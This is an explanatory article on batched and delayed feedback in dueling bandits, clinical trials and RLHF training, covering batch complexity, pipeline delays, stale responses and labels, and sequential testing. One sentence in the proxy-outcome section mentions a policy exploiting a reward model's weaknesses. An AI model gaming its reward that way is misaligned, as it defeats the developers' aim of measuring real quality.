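When the feedback is a preference label between two options instead of a score for one, theorists call the problem a dueling bandit. An option's gap is the best option's chance of beating it, minus one half. The regret of a comparison is the average of the two compared options' gaps. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies how an algorithm performs when it has only B rounds.

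The simplest method from Agarwal and colleagues compares every surviving pair the same number of times in each round. It drops any option that loses to another by more than a margin, then multiplies the number of comparisons per pair by T^(1/B) for the next round. Its regret grows in proportion to T^(1/B) log T, so the multiples of 27, 7.2 and 2.7 apply here too. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the factor T^(1/B), even when the options have a consistent order. About log T rounds are again enough to match the sequential rate, apart from smaller factors.

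The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as options are added, and ten options already make 45 pairs. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, avoided comparing every pair. In each round, their method chose as its candidate the option that had convincingly beaten the most others. It then compared the options the candidate had beaten only with the candidate, and compared the rest with every remaining option. On several real datasets, this method performed almost as well as fully sequential algorithms while using about log T rounds.

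Both guarantees hold only if one option beats every other more than half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is true whenever a single option has the highest reward. If majority preferences are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no such option exists and the guarantees don't apply.

Batches can also make each comparison more informative. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) chose whole batches of pairs by optimal experimental design, which selects the set of comparisons expected to reveal most about the hidden reward. Because the algorithm fixes each batch in advance, many raters can work on it at once.

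### Finding the best option

Regret is an odd measure for a labeling project. In a dueling bandit, the only comparison with no regret is the best option against itself, which provides no new information. A developer who wants to know which of several fixed model versions is best would rather limit the chance of a wrong answer and use as few labels as possible.

Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, asked how many batches that goal requires. They give each problem a difficulty D, which sets the number of observations that an efficient method needs. For two options, D is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap makes the problem four times as hard. An algorithm that promises to be efficient for every difficulty from some minimum upward needs a number of batches that grows nearly as fast as

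ln(D / D_min)

and their own algorithm uses a number of that order. It samples the options equally in growing batches until it can estimate how difficult the problem is and how to divide the remaining observations. A final phase then uses that division.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of rounds needed. If the difficulty is known in advance, the algorithm needs at most five batches. But planners can badly misjudge the difficulty, and RATPAC's planners overestimated it by a factor of about 14. A developer who has compared similar model versions before may have a much narrower range to search.

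Tuynman and Degenne also discuss an earlier algorithm that always finishes in three batches. It is consistent with their lower bound because its guarantee on the number of observations applies only as the permitted chance of error approaches zero. At an ordinary error rate such as 5%, it may need far more observations than an efficient method would.

### Getting the same comparisons twice

Batching also helps when somebody wants to check a result by repeating the study. A fully adaptive method chooses each comparison based on earlier votes, so a few different votes at the start can lead a second run to make different comparisons. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, point out that this is likely with human raters, who agreed on only about 73% of comparisons in one well-known language model project.

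An algorithm is replicable at level ρ if two runs choose the same pair at every step with probability at least 1 − ρ. The runs share the algorithm's internal random numbers but receive fresh votes. Batching helps because votes cannot affect which pairs come next within a batch. The runs can diverge only at the end of a batch, when the algorithm decides which options to drop.

Rounding makes those decisions more likely to agree. Both runs round their estimated scores to the same randomly placed grid. If the grid's points are 0.1 apart and the runs estimate an option's score as 0.56 and 0.57, the two numbers round differently only 10% of the time. When the rounded scores match, both runs keep the same options and their next batches are identical.

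Deb and colleagues tested this by having a language model summarize Wikipedia articles in six styles and another copy of the model judge pairs of summaries. The target was agreement throughout a run in at least 75% of cases. Batching with rounding achieved 79.5%, batching alone 29%, and the sequential method 0%. The judge was a model told to prefer long summaries for a humanities student, so the test does not show how well the method handles disagreement among people.

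Requiring replicability raises the upper bound on regret. For the tested algorithm, the bound grows with K²/ρ² on top of the usual dependence on the gaps, so halving ρ, the permitted rate of disagreement, quadruples the bound. Nobody knows yet whether the K² is necessary. Plain batching is already of some use to an auditor, because each batch has a fixed list of comparisons that somebody else can repeat.

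### Several decisions in a row

In reinforcement learning more generally, unlike in a bandit problem, one decision affects which situations come next, as when an AI agent works through a task in H steps. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, review how few policy changes such learning needs. They give practical reasons for keeping the number small, including the resources needed to deploy each new policy and the testing and approval it may require.

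For problems small enough to list every situation and action, about H log log T batches give near-optimal regret. The factor H arises because an algorithm can't learn what to do at the fifth step, for example, until it has learned how to reach the situations that occur there. If only the final policy matters, 2H rounds are enough, whatever T is.

If a developer treats a whole response as a single decision, H = 1 and the bandit result applies. A task with 30 dependent steps would need many more rounds. These results show how the number of rounds grows with task length, but they don't give a number for real systems, because nobody can list every text that a language model might read or write.

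### When a few rounds are not enough

The small numbers depend on future cases resembling past ones. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the best option depend on d known features of each case, such as a patient's age or the type of prompt. If the features are drawn at random from a normal distribution, about log log(T/d²) batches are enough.

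If the features can follow any pattern, including one chosen by an opponent, matching fully adaptive performance takes at least about √T batches, and about √(dT) are enough. For T = 20,000 cases and d = 10 features, these rates are 141 and 447. An opponent can wait for a batch to begin and then send many cases of an unfamiliar kind, which the algorithm must handle before it can learn from any of them. Ordinary user requests are probably closer to the random case, whereas attempts to break a model's safeguards are closer to the opponent's.

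The options themselves can also change. Esfandiari and colleagues show the damage with two options that both fail every time until a random moment, when one of them starts to succeed every time. The algorithm cannot learn which one until the current batch ends, so it loses on average at least a quarter of that batch's length. The change is also more likely to fall in a long batch than in a short one. The expected loss is therefore at least

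(b₁² + b₂² + … + b_B²) / (4T)

where b₁ to b_B are the batch sizes. With B equal batches this comes to T/(4B), and unequal batches make it larger. Three equal batches of 20,000 observations lose at least 1,667 successes, while the growing schedule of 287, 4,573 and 15,140 loses at least 3,128. The schedule that works best for fixed options is thus nearly twice as bad here, because its last batch is so long.

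Most of these theorems assume that the options exist from the start, so they leave out any gain from producing a better model each round. Only experiments on language models can measure that gain. The theorems also assume that all of a batch's results are available before the next batch begins.

Raters' preferences may drift even if the model stays the same. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a user's preferences can switch even once, an assistant that never uses feedback received after acting makes errors in proportion to T. An assistant that corrects itself after the first error following each switch makes errors only in proportion to the number of switches. The proof assumes that one piece of feedback reveals the right action, which a noisy preference label does not.

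With noisier feedback, learning again after a change takes many observations. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) describes a trade-off in which keeping more past results reduces random error but introduces bias if conditions have changed. Shorter batches help by revealing a change sooner. In the example with one sudden change, twenty equal rounds would lower the unavoidable loss to 250. But in the labeling project described earlier, twenty rounds take 120 days, compared with 35 days for three, which gives preferences more time to drift.

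## What happens when results arrive after the next allocation has been made?

In most trials and labeling projects, unlike in the batch theorems, new cases keep arriving while people wait for results. Those cases receive a stale allocation, meaning one computed before relevant results arrived. Investigators can avoid this by pausing enrollment until the results come in, but this makes the study longer. If they keep enrolling, they collect data under an old rule and may later find that they did not need all of it.

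Cases that have entered a study but have no results yet are pipeline observations. With steady arrivals, their number is

arrival rate × delay

### A trial with a one-year outcome

*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm group-sequential ...* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) describes a trial that compares a drug with standard care, where each patient's outcome takes a year to observe. Its three analyses use the results of 66, 134 and 200 patients, while a trial with a single analysis would need 196. To finish recruiting in about two years, the investigators enroll 8 patients a month. By the time the first 66 patients have results, another 8 × 12 = 96 have enrolled and are still awaiting theirs. If the trial stops at that point, those 96 will have taken part needlessly.

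By then, the trial has also enrolled 162 of its 200 patients, so stopping spares at most 38. The second analysis can't spare any, because its results arrive in month 29, after enrollment ends in month 25. The design also uses O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, which are very strict at the first analysis and loosen later. If the drug works as well as the planners hoped, the chance of stopping at the first analysis is only about 3%. On average the trial would enroll about 199 patients, slightly more than the design with one analysis. With immediate results, the average would be about 168.

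Pausing would preserve that saving but could make the trial much longer. A trial that ran to the end would spend 25 months recruiting and 12 months waiting after each of its three groups, or 61 months in all, compared with about 36 months for the design with one analysis.

Investigators can still reach a conclusion early if they continue to enroll, because the first patients' results arrive on the same date whether or not others are enrolling. With steady recruitment, the expected time to a conclusion is the delay plus the time needed to enroll the average number of patients whose results the trial uses. Here that is 12 + 168/8 = 33 months, about three and a half months sooner than with a single analysis, although the trial enrolls just as many patients.

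### How long a delay the savings can survive

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the calculation for trials that recruit steadily over 24 months and would need 137 patients with one analysis. These trials can stop early if the new treatment is clearly better, or if it is doing no better than the control. The table gives the average number of patients enrolled when recruitment continues throughout:

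| Delay | Two analyses | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 99 | 96 | 95 |
| 3 months | 116 | 114 | 114 | 116 |
| 6 months | 125 | 128 | 133 | 137 |
| 9 months | 135 | 141 | 146 | 155 |
| 12 months | 145 | 147 | 159 | 168 |

When results are immediate, adding analyses makes the trial smaller. With a three-month delay, the number of analyses barely affects the trial's size, and with a delay of six months or more, each added analysis makes it larger. Designs with more analyses have a higher maximum size, so they must recruit faster to finish in 24 months, and faster recruitment means more patients have enrolled but don't yet have results at each analysis.

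Efficiency lost is the share of the expected saving that delay removes. A six-month delay removes 63% of the saving with two analyses and 99% with five. Interpolation between the published figures suggests that the saving disappears when the delay reaches about 40% of the recruitment period with two analyses, 32% with three and 25% with five. The loss depends only on this ratio, so an 18-month delay in a 36-month recruitment period removes about the same share as a 12-month delay in a 24-month period. If recruitment speeds up throughout the trial, as it may when new hospitals keep joining, a six-month delay removes the whole saving even with two analyses.

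These percentages depend on the stopping rule. Losses tend to be smaller under a rule that seldom stops a trial at the first analyses. Mukherjee and colleagues found much smaller losses for symmetric thresholds, under which a trial almost never stops just because the treatment looks disappointing.

In some real trials, results arrive much too late for an interim analysis to reduce enrolment. One study of agomelatine for schizophrenia planned to recruit 220 people in seven months and measure their symptoms at 24 weeks. Its public registration does not give the number of analyses. If there were three, the first would have used results from 74 people, when the other 146 had already enrolled but did not yet have 24-week results. A trial with a single analysis would have needed only 214 people.

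### Moving the analyses later

Scheduling analyses later can recover some of the loss, because fewer patients remain to be enrolled and the pipeline cannot grow as large, but this helps less often than one might hope. With four analyses and a six-month delay, moving the interim analyses from 25%, 50% and 75% of the patients to 40%, 60% and 80% lowers the average enrollment from 133 to about 126.

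In trials with three analyses, scheduling the interim analyses later helped noticeably only when results were delayed by nine months or more. At those delays, even trials with the better schedules enrolled more than the 137 patients of a single-analysis trial, so dropping the interim analyses would have been the best remedy. At a three-month delay, moving the interim analyses to 60% and 90% raised average enrollment from 114 to 120 patients.

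The advice can even reverse under symmetric thresholds, where the schedule with the earliest looks lost the least. Looks at 60% and 90% lost all their benefit when the delay reached eight months, while evenly spaced looks kept some benefit until twelve. Planners therefore have to run the calculation for the stopping rule they intend to use.

Statisticians can also design the stopping rule to account for results that have not yet arrived. Mukherjee and colleagues point to tests that Hampson and Jennison published in 2013, including one that minimizes the average sample size for a given delay. Trialists seldom use these tests, and even the optimal one cannot recover all of the benefit lost to the delay.

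Delay does less harm when researchers use an interim analysis only to decide how much larger the trial should be. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of sample size re-estimation* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2026) gives the example of a trial of mepolizumab, a drug for a rare blood disorder. Its planners started with a target of 80 patients and meant to revise it after 60. The outcome took 32 weeks, and about 6 patients enrolled each month, so roughly 48 more would have joined during the wait, for a total of 108. The revised target was 100, and the trial enrolled 108. If the revised target had been 120, the maximum allowed, the delay would have done no harm, because the trial would have needed all of those patients.

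### Why adaptive randomization copes in the long run

Late results also keep some of their value in response-adaptive randomization, because a result that arrives too late to inform the next patient's assignment can still guide the assignment of patients who enroll afterward.

Zhang (2014), in *Response-adaptive randomization*, sets out a condition under which delay leaves the long-run behavior of many such designs unchanged. Take the chance that a patient's result is still missing after another ℓ patients have arrived. The condition is that this chance never exceeds

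C / ℓ^β

for some constant C and some β of at least 2. The number of missing results then grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of patients. Chance alone makes the number of successes vary by about √n, so in a large enough trial the missing results matter less than luck does. The allocation settles at the same proportions as it would with immediate results, and varies around them by the same amount.

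Many kinds of delay meet this condition. A fixed delay does, because each result is in after a certain number of further arrivals. The common model in which patients arrive at random and waiting times are exponentially distributed also meets it. If an average of 12 patients arrive while a result is pending, the chance that the result is still missing after 50 arrivals is (12/13)^50, or about 2%.

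The theorem assumes that the pipeline stays the same size as the trial grows. A pipeline of 96 is nearly half of a 200-patient trial but 0.5% of a trial with 20,000. If investigators instead enlarge a trial by recruiting faster, the pipeline grows in proportion, and the share of results that are missing does not shrink. Labeling projects usually grow this way, because developers who want more labels hire more raters, so the theorem is less reassuring for these projects than it first appears.

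Robertson and colleagues give a more practical guide. In simulations, a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, is essentially unaffected if more than 60% of responses are available by the end of recruitment. With steady recruitment and a fixed delay, this means a delay shorter than 40% of the recruitment period. This guide applies only to power, and the benefit to patients begins to shrink at shorter delays.

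In a recent simulation, delayed results reduced the advantage of adaptive allocation. *Efficient response-adaptive randomization for multi-arm trials with prioritized composite endpoints* (Mukherjee, 2026; a different author of that name) modeled a three-arm melanoma trial with 300 patients. One of its three outcomes, tumor response, arrived after a random delay. With almost no delay, 41.6% of patients received the best treatment. The share fell to 40.2% with an average delay of 1.5 months and to 39.0% with four months. Equal allocation would give 33.3%, so the longest delay removed about a third of the advantage. Power stayed at 100%, but the treatments differed so much that this comparison could hardly have revealed a loss of power.

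### Why small trials still suffer

Williamson, Jacko and Jaki (2022), in *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure and the impact of delayed responses*, simulated trials with only 75 patients. Their rule works backward from the end of the trial to find the assignment that should produce the most successes. It then gives each patient the preferred treatment with probability 0.9, and it penalizes leaving either arm with less than 15% of patients.

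When the true success rates were 50% and 10%, about 83% of patients received the better treatment if results were immediate. The share fell to about 73% when 25 patients were always awaiting results, and to around 60% when 50 were. With 75, no result arrived in time to affect allocation, so patients were randomized equally.

Until the first result arrives, the rule can only randomize equally, so delay works like a forced burn-in. With a pipeline of 25, this burn-in lasts a third of the trial. Longer delays raised power and made the estimated difference between treatments less biased, as a planned burn-in usually does. Most of the gain in power came from the shorter delays, and going from no delay to a pipeline of 5 added about as much as going from 5 to 15.

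Waiting for results would help more with a version of the rule that lacked the random element and the penalty. With 5 patients in the pipeline, that version gave about 91% of patients the better treatment, but its power was only about 50%. The version with safeguards gave 81% of patients the better treatment and had more than 90% power. Randomized play-the-winner, the milder urn rule from the ECMO trial, had high power at every delay but gave only 63% of patients the better treatment. Late results affect it less because it adapts so little to begin with.

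Random delays did less damage than fixed ones. Even when the average wait was 100 patients, longer than the whole trial, the rule with safeguards gave about 67% of patients the better treatment, because enough results came early for it to begin adapting. An average delay can therefore make a study look less adaptable than it is.

### Using an earlier outcome

Investigators can shorten the wait by adapting to a proxy, an outcome they can observe sooner. Williamson and colleagues describe a trial in depressive disorder whose main outcome took about eight weeks to observe. The investigators adjusted the allocation using an earlier yes-or-no measure instead. Wason, Brocklehurst and Yap (2019), in *When to keep it simple*, caution that the proxy must strongly predict the main outcome and that the association between the two may change.

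An imperfect proxy can make a difference between treatments harder to detect. Suppose the proxy agrees with the final outcome for 80% of patients, regardless of their treatment or result. A true difference of 20 percentage points then appears as 12, because the errors move the rates in both arms toward 50%. The number of patients needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to its square, so a trial using the proxy needs about 2.8 times as many. The proxy may still be worth using if it arrives in one month and the final outcome takes twelve. But if it is more accurate for one treatment than for the other, it can favor the wrong arm, and adding patients will not correct the error.

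A reward model is arguably also a proxy outcome, since it scores a response immediately, while a rater's judgment may take days. This comparison is an inference, but it fits the earlier warning that a policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

### Planning around the delay

If delays differ between treatments, the best allocation can change over time. Suppose a trial has two stages of 100 patients. Treatment A's results arrive immediately, but B's take a full stage, so the final analysis will exclude everyone who receives B in the second stage. Equal allocation in both stages yields 100 usable results for A and 50 for B. Giving B to 75 patients in the first stage and 25 in the second still assigns 100 patients to each treatment but yields 75 usable results for B. If individual outcomes vary equally under both treatments, the variance of the estimated difference falls by 22%.

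*Covariate Adjusted Response Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (Ma, Wang and Wei, 2025) develops a general method based on this principle. The method was motivated by a trial in Tanzania that offered cash to people living with HIV for staying in care. Clinics measured viral load after six months, but some participants missed the appointment. Results came in faster from those who had received cash, and within that group, faster from women than from men.

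For each treatment and type of participant, the method calculates the expected number of results to arrive before the study ends. It chooses the allocation for each stage to minimize the variance of the final estimate. In one simulated group, this variance was 1.62, compared with 2.95 under the standard rule, which ignores delay. The lower figure assumes the investigators know the pattern of delays beforehand.

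In practice, researchers have to learn how long results take to arrive as the trial proceeds. After three stages, they can't yet have observed how many results take four stages. Ma and colleagues tried three assumptions about results still missing beyond the observed range: that none would ever arrive, that all would arrive one stage later, and something in between. In simulations, all three gave valid estimates and served the trial's goals better than ordinary randomization.

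The method also requires the length of the delay to be unrelated to the outcome among similar people on the same treatment. Preference labels could easily violate this. If raters finish easy comparisons first, the labels available at an update will overrepresent prompts on which one response is plainly better.

A simpler approach is to update in stages, using whatever results have arrived. *The design of a Bayesian adaptive clinical trial of tranexamic acid* describes a planned trial in severely injured children that would start adapting after 500 patients and update after every 250 more, up to 1,750. Each update would include only children whose outcomes had been observed. This approach needs no model of the delay, but enough patients must remain to be recruited once results begin to arrive. *A Bayesian adaptive design for biomarker trials with linked treatments* points out that if an outcome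 takes six months to observe, a trial that enrolls everyone within six months cannot adapt at all.

### A quarter of the labels

In the labeling project described earlier, raters receive 1,000 comparisons a day, and labeling plus retraining takes five days. If the developer never pauses, the pipeline holds 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 comparisons at each update, a quarter of the 20,000-comparison budget. Under any schedule, the original model has to supply the responses for the first 5,000 comparisons.

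Delay changes the earlier formula for how many results a decision can draw on. If L comparisons go out during the delay and each batch contains b, the rule for comparison i can use

b × ⌊(i − 1 − L) / b⌋

results, or none if the figure is negative. With batches of 5,000, this halves the 10,000 results that comparison number 12,000 could draw on without delay.

The formula separates two quantities that people easily confuse. The update interval, b, is the number of comparisons between one update and the next. The lag, L, is the number that go out between sending a comparison and being able to use its result. After the opening phase, the average number of earlier results that an allocation has to do without is about L plus half of b:

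| Comparisons between updates | Average results missing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 64 | 5,032 |
| 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 5,000 | 7,500 |

Reducing the batch size from 5,000 to 1,000 removes over a quarter of the staleness. Updating after every comparison removes only another 9%. By contrast, cutting the turnaround from five days to three would reduce the number of missing results in every row by 2,000.

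A developer who is only comparing two fixed versions of a model has a shorter lag, since there is no retraining to wait for. Without delay, one interim analysis lowers the average number of labels needed from 10,000 to about 7,760, because the project has a 58.9% chance of stopping after 5,500. If labels take one day to come back at 1,000 a day, stopping early uses another 1,000 labels, which raises the average to about 8,350 and removes about a quarter of the saving.

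In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), Joulani, György and Szepesvári bounded the regret that delay adds in bandit problems where each option's results come from a fixed distribution. For each inferior option, the added regret is at most the gap between its average result and the best option's, times the expected maximum number of its results outstanding at once. If two options' success rates differ by 0.1 and at most 5,000 results are outstanding at once, delay adds a loss of at most 500 successes, however long the project runs.

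If results can follow any pattern, including one chosen by an opponent, delay multiplies regret instead. One way to handle a fixed delay of L observations is to run L + 1 copies of an algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has its last result before its next turn. Each then learns from only T/(L + 1) observations and has a regret of roughly the square root of that number. Added together, the copies have a regret of about

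√((L + 1) × T)

Ignoring constants, this is about 10,000 for T = 20,000 and L = 5,000, compared with 141 without delay. The difference between an additive and a multiplicative penalty suggests that late feedback does far more harm when people keep changing their attacks than when comparing fixed model versions.

### What goes stale in a language model

A late result in a drug trial still describes the same drug. But when a developer updates a language model, the responses, the reward model and the labels can all go out of date, and each needs a different remedy.

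Stale responses, meaning those generated by an earlier policy, may contain mistakes that the current policy no longer makes and seldom show the mistakes it does make. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give a small example of how training on them can go wrong. Three possible responses have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy generated them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. A basic training rule strengthens each response in proportion to how often it appears times how far its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second-best response and 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the best. If the developer keeps training on these data, the policy settles on the second-best response because the old policy generated it more often.

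A reward model becomes outdated when the policy starts producing responses unlike those that raters compared. Its scores may then be wrong even though the responses come from the current policy. Reweighting old responses to resemble new ones does not correct the scores, so the developer needs labels on current responses.

Labels become outdated when the developer changes the instructions to raters. Suppose that, for some kind of pair, 80% of raters prefer response A under the old instructions and only 30% do under the new ones. If half of the labels are old, a reward model fitted to all of them will learn a 55% preference for A, even though most raters prefer the other response under the new instructions. No adjustment to the responses can fix this, because raters used different criteria for the old labels. If the developer records the version of the instructions with each label, it can at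 least find the affected comparisons and have them rated again. Raters' judgments can also drift while the instructions stay the same.

The effect of slow labeling depends on the training method. In the usual form of RLHF, the policy update doesn't need raters, so the delay mainly leaves the reward model outdated. Some methods train the policy directly on the labeled pairs, without a reward model, so the same delay means the policy is trained on outdated responses.

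### How much staleness training tolerates

Developers often accept somewhat outdated training data to save computing time. If writing responses and adjusting the model happen in turn, the hardware for one sits idle while the other runs. *Asynchronous RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Noukhovitch and colleagues, ran both at once, so the model trained on responses from a slightly earlier version of itself. On one task, an eight-billion-parameter model finished training about 40% faster than it did when the two jobs alternated, and it performed equally well at the end. A reward model scored the responses, so the experiment involved no wait for human raters.

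Yao and colleagues varied the interval and the lag separately. The interval was the number of training steps between updates to the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) of the model writing the responses. The lag was how far the writing of responses ran ahead of training on them. One condition combined an interval of 16 steps with a lag of 8, so once training was under way, responses were between about 8 and 23 steps old when training used them. The tasks included school mathematics and the use of software tools, and were scored automatically rather than by people.

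They tested versions of GRPO, a popular method in which the model writes several responses to each prompt. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. GRPO has two features that can help with old responses.

One remedy is importance sampling, which weights old data by how probable they are under the current policy compared with the old one. If the current policy is twice as likely to produce a piece of text, that text counts double. These weights become unmanageable for a whole response because the differences multiply across tokens (the word fragments that models write in). If each of 200 tokens is 5% more probable, the response is about 17,000 times more probable. GRPO therefore weights each token separately, which is more stable but no longer exactly correct.

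The other feature is clipping, which limits how far training can move the policy using old data. At the usual setting, a token in a good response stops affecting training once it is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was under the old policy, and a token in a bad response does so once its probability falls below 0.8 times the old value.

Clipping mattered much more than the importance weights. In the mathematics experiments, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the weights made almost no difference, but removing clipping as well made training collapse. Yao and colleagues also found that the usual clipping limits were tighter than necessary. Widening them from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.4 and 3.0 sped up learning, and reduced stability only in a stress test where all the data came from the original model.

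On school mathematics, dropping some low-reward responses or giving extra weight to high-reward ones also helped, about as much as the wider limits did. With a larger model and a harder set of mathematics problems, giving extra weight to high-reward responses led to higher rewards than standard GRPO and moved the policy about as far from its starting point. Yao and colleagues do not prove that any of these corrections always improves the policy.

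It is unclear how far this tolerance extends to human feedback. If the labeling project updated its model after every 64 comparisons, as in the online schedule of Asghari and colleagues, a lag of 5,000 comparisons would put each label about 78 updates behind. That is roughly three times the greatest age in the mixed condition or more, although the size of an update differs between the two methods. These experiments also tested only stale responses, because an automatic check of a mathematics answer remains correct however old the answer is. They don't measure how long a reward model, or a set of labels collected under earlier instructions, stays useful.

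## How much does repeated looking raise the rate of false findings?

Frequent checking has a cost even when results arrive at once, because every look at the data gives chance another opportunity to produce a false finding. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated the size of this effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and investigators declare a difference whenever the gap between them exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A single look has a 5% chance of a type I error. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of looks:

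| Looks | Evenly spaced | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

These figures come from the University of Washington lecture slides *Interim Monitoring*. With even spacing, the second look adds 3.3 percentage points, instead of the nearly 5 it would add if the two tests were independent, because half of its data also went into the first look. In the worst case, the looks share almost no data. For example, if investigators look after 10 observations and again after 10,000, the tests are practically independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

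*Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, lecture notes by Zhang (not the Zhang who studied delayed responses), gives the same rates for five and ten looks, then 32% for 50 looks and 53% for 1,000. With enough looks, the rate approaches 100%. A theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm shows that the gap chance produces between two equally effective treatments keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, where n is the number of observations. This value is only 2.6 when n is a trillion, but it grows without limit, so the gap eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

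Companies that test changes to their websites often make the mistake of monitoring results continuously while using statistical methods meant for a single look, according to Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*.

### Raising the thresholds

The simplest correction is to use the same stricter threshold at every look, a rule that Stuart Pocock published in 1977 and that the earlier table of savings from early stopping uses. With five evenly spaced looks, the threshold is 2.41 standard errors, equivalent to testing at 1.6% each time instead of 5%. With ten looks, it is 2.56, or 1.06%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* notes that McPherson had arrived at 1.07% for ten looks three years before Pocock.

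Pocock's rule makes it easy to stop early but remains strict at the end. A trial that reaches its fifth look with a gap of 2.2 standard errors has to report no difference, even though the same data would have been convincing without the earlier looks. Pocock later recommended against the procedure.

An older rule, by Haybittle and Peto, avoids this by requiring a difference of 3 standard errors at interim looks and only 1.96 at the last. Oddly, a trial could continue after reaching 2.9 at its second-to-last look, and the investigators could then declare a difference at the end even if later patients had partly reversed the trend and weakened the evidence.

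Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming found the most steeply falling thresholds that rule this out. In their 1979 design, the threshold at look k is a constant divided by √k, and for five looks the constant is 4.56. Dividing by √k means that one treatment needs the same total lead over the other to stop the trial at any look. A lead that size is far harder to build from a fifth of the data than from all of it.

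Both designs require planners to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that requirement in 1983 with the spending function, which treats the permitted error rate as a budget and sets how much of it the trial may have used by each point. If t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far, the most popular version allows a cumulative chance of a false alarm in each direction of

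2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414 / √t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula gives 2.5% at t = 1, or 5% for both directions together. At the halfway point, the trial has spent only about 0.3 of those 5 percentage points. At each look, software finds the threshold that brings the total chance of a false alarm up to the permitted amount.

For five even looks, the three designs have these thresholds, in standard errors:

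| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Lan-DeMets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| Added to the maximum sample | 21% | 3% | about 2% |

The last row assumes a 90% chance of detecting the planned difference. If that difference is real, O'Brien and Fleming's design uses 75% of the fixed sample on average, a little more than Pocock's. Zhang reports that designers still prefer the stricter early thresholds for most trials, partly because early data tend to be less reliable and partly because most trials have historically failed to find a difference, which makes a low maximum sample size more valuable.

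A spending function is useful when looks come at irregular times. In the University of Washington example, a trial plans to end after 200 deaths, and its monitoring board meets after 58 and 110. The thresholds are 4.00 at the first meeting, 2.81 at the second and 1.97 at the end. The board does not have to choose its dates beforehand, but the dates must not depend on the results. If members call an extra meeting because the last result was nearly significant, the limit on the rate of false findings is no longer guaranteed.

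The heart trial CAST, which used a spending function, tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors were so sure of the drugs that some thought it unethical to withhold them. The board's plan spent 1.25 percentage points of error evenly during the trial and kept another 1.25 for the end, with the same allowance for harm as for benefit. By April 1989 there had been 48 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests, 35 of them in patients on the drugs. The board now expected about 300 such events instead of the 425 originally planned, so it recalculated the fraction of data collected as 16%, which gave a threshold of 2.97 standard errors. The observed gap was 3.22 standard errors in the direction of harm, and the board stopped the two drugs that seemed responsible.

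### Betting against "no difference"

Anytime-valid methods remove the remaining restriction on timing, because their guarantee holds however often people look and whatever their reason for stopping. The usual explanation involves a gambler who bets against the claim that there is no difference.

Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, used such bets to decide when a language model had produced enough answers to a question for one answer to be a genuine majority. Their formula also suits a comparison between two models. The gambler starts with 1 and, after each comparison, multiplies the current wealth by

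1 + λ × (X − ½)

where X is 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies wealth by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. If the models are equally good, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so wealth cannot grow on average. If the new model really wins 60% of the time, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 200 comparisons.

Reaching 20 justifies rejecting "no difference" at the 5% level. If the models were equal and the chance of ever reaching 20 were greater than 5%, a gambler who started with 1 and quit on reaching 20 would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. In general, when the models are equal, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This holds even if the gambler changes λ after every comparison, as long as each bet is placed before the result is known. Betting badly delays a true finding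 but does not raise the chance of a false one above α.

Statisticians call the gambler's wealth an e-value. For a one-sided test at 2.5%, the threshold is 1/0.025 = 40. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, a 2026 guide, explains that, unlike group sequential designs, an e-value test uses the same threshold at every look and needs neither a planned number of looks nor a spending function.

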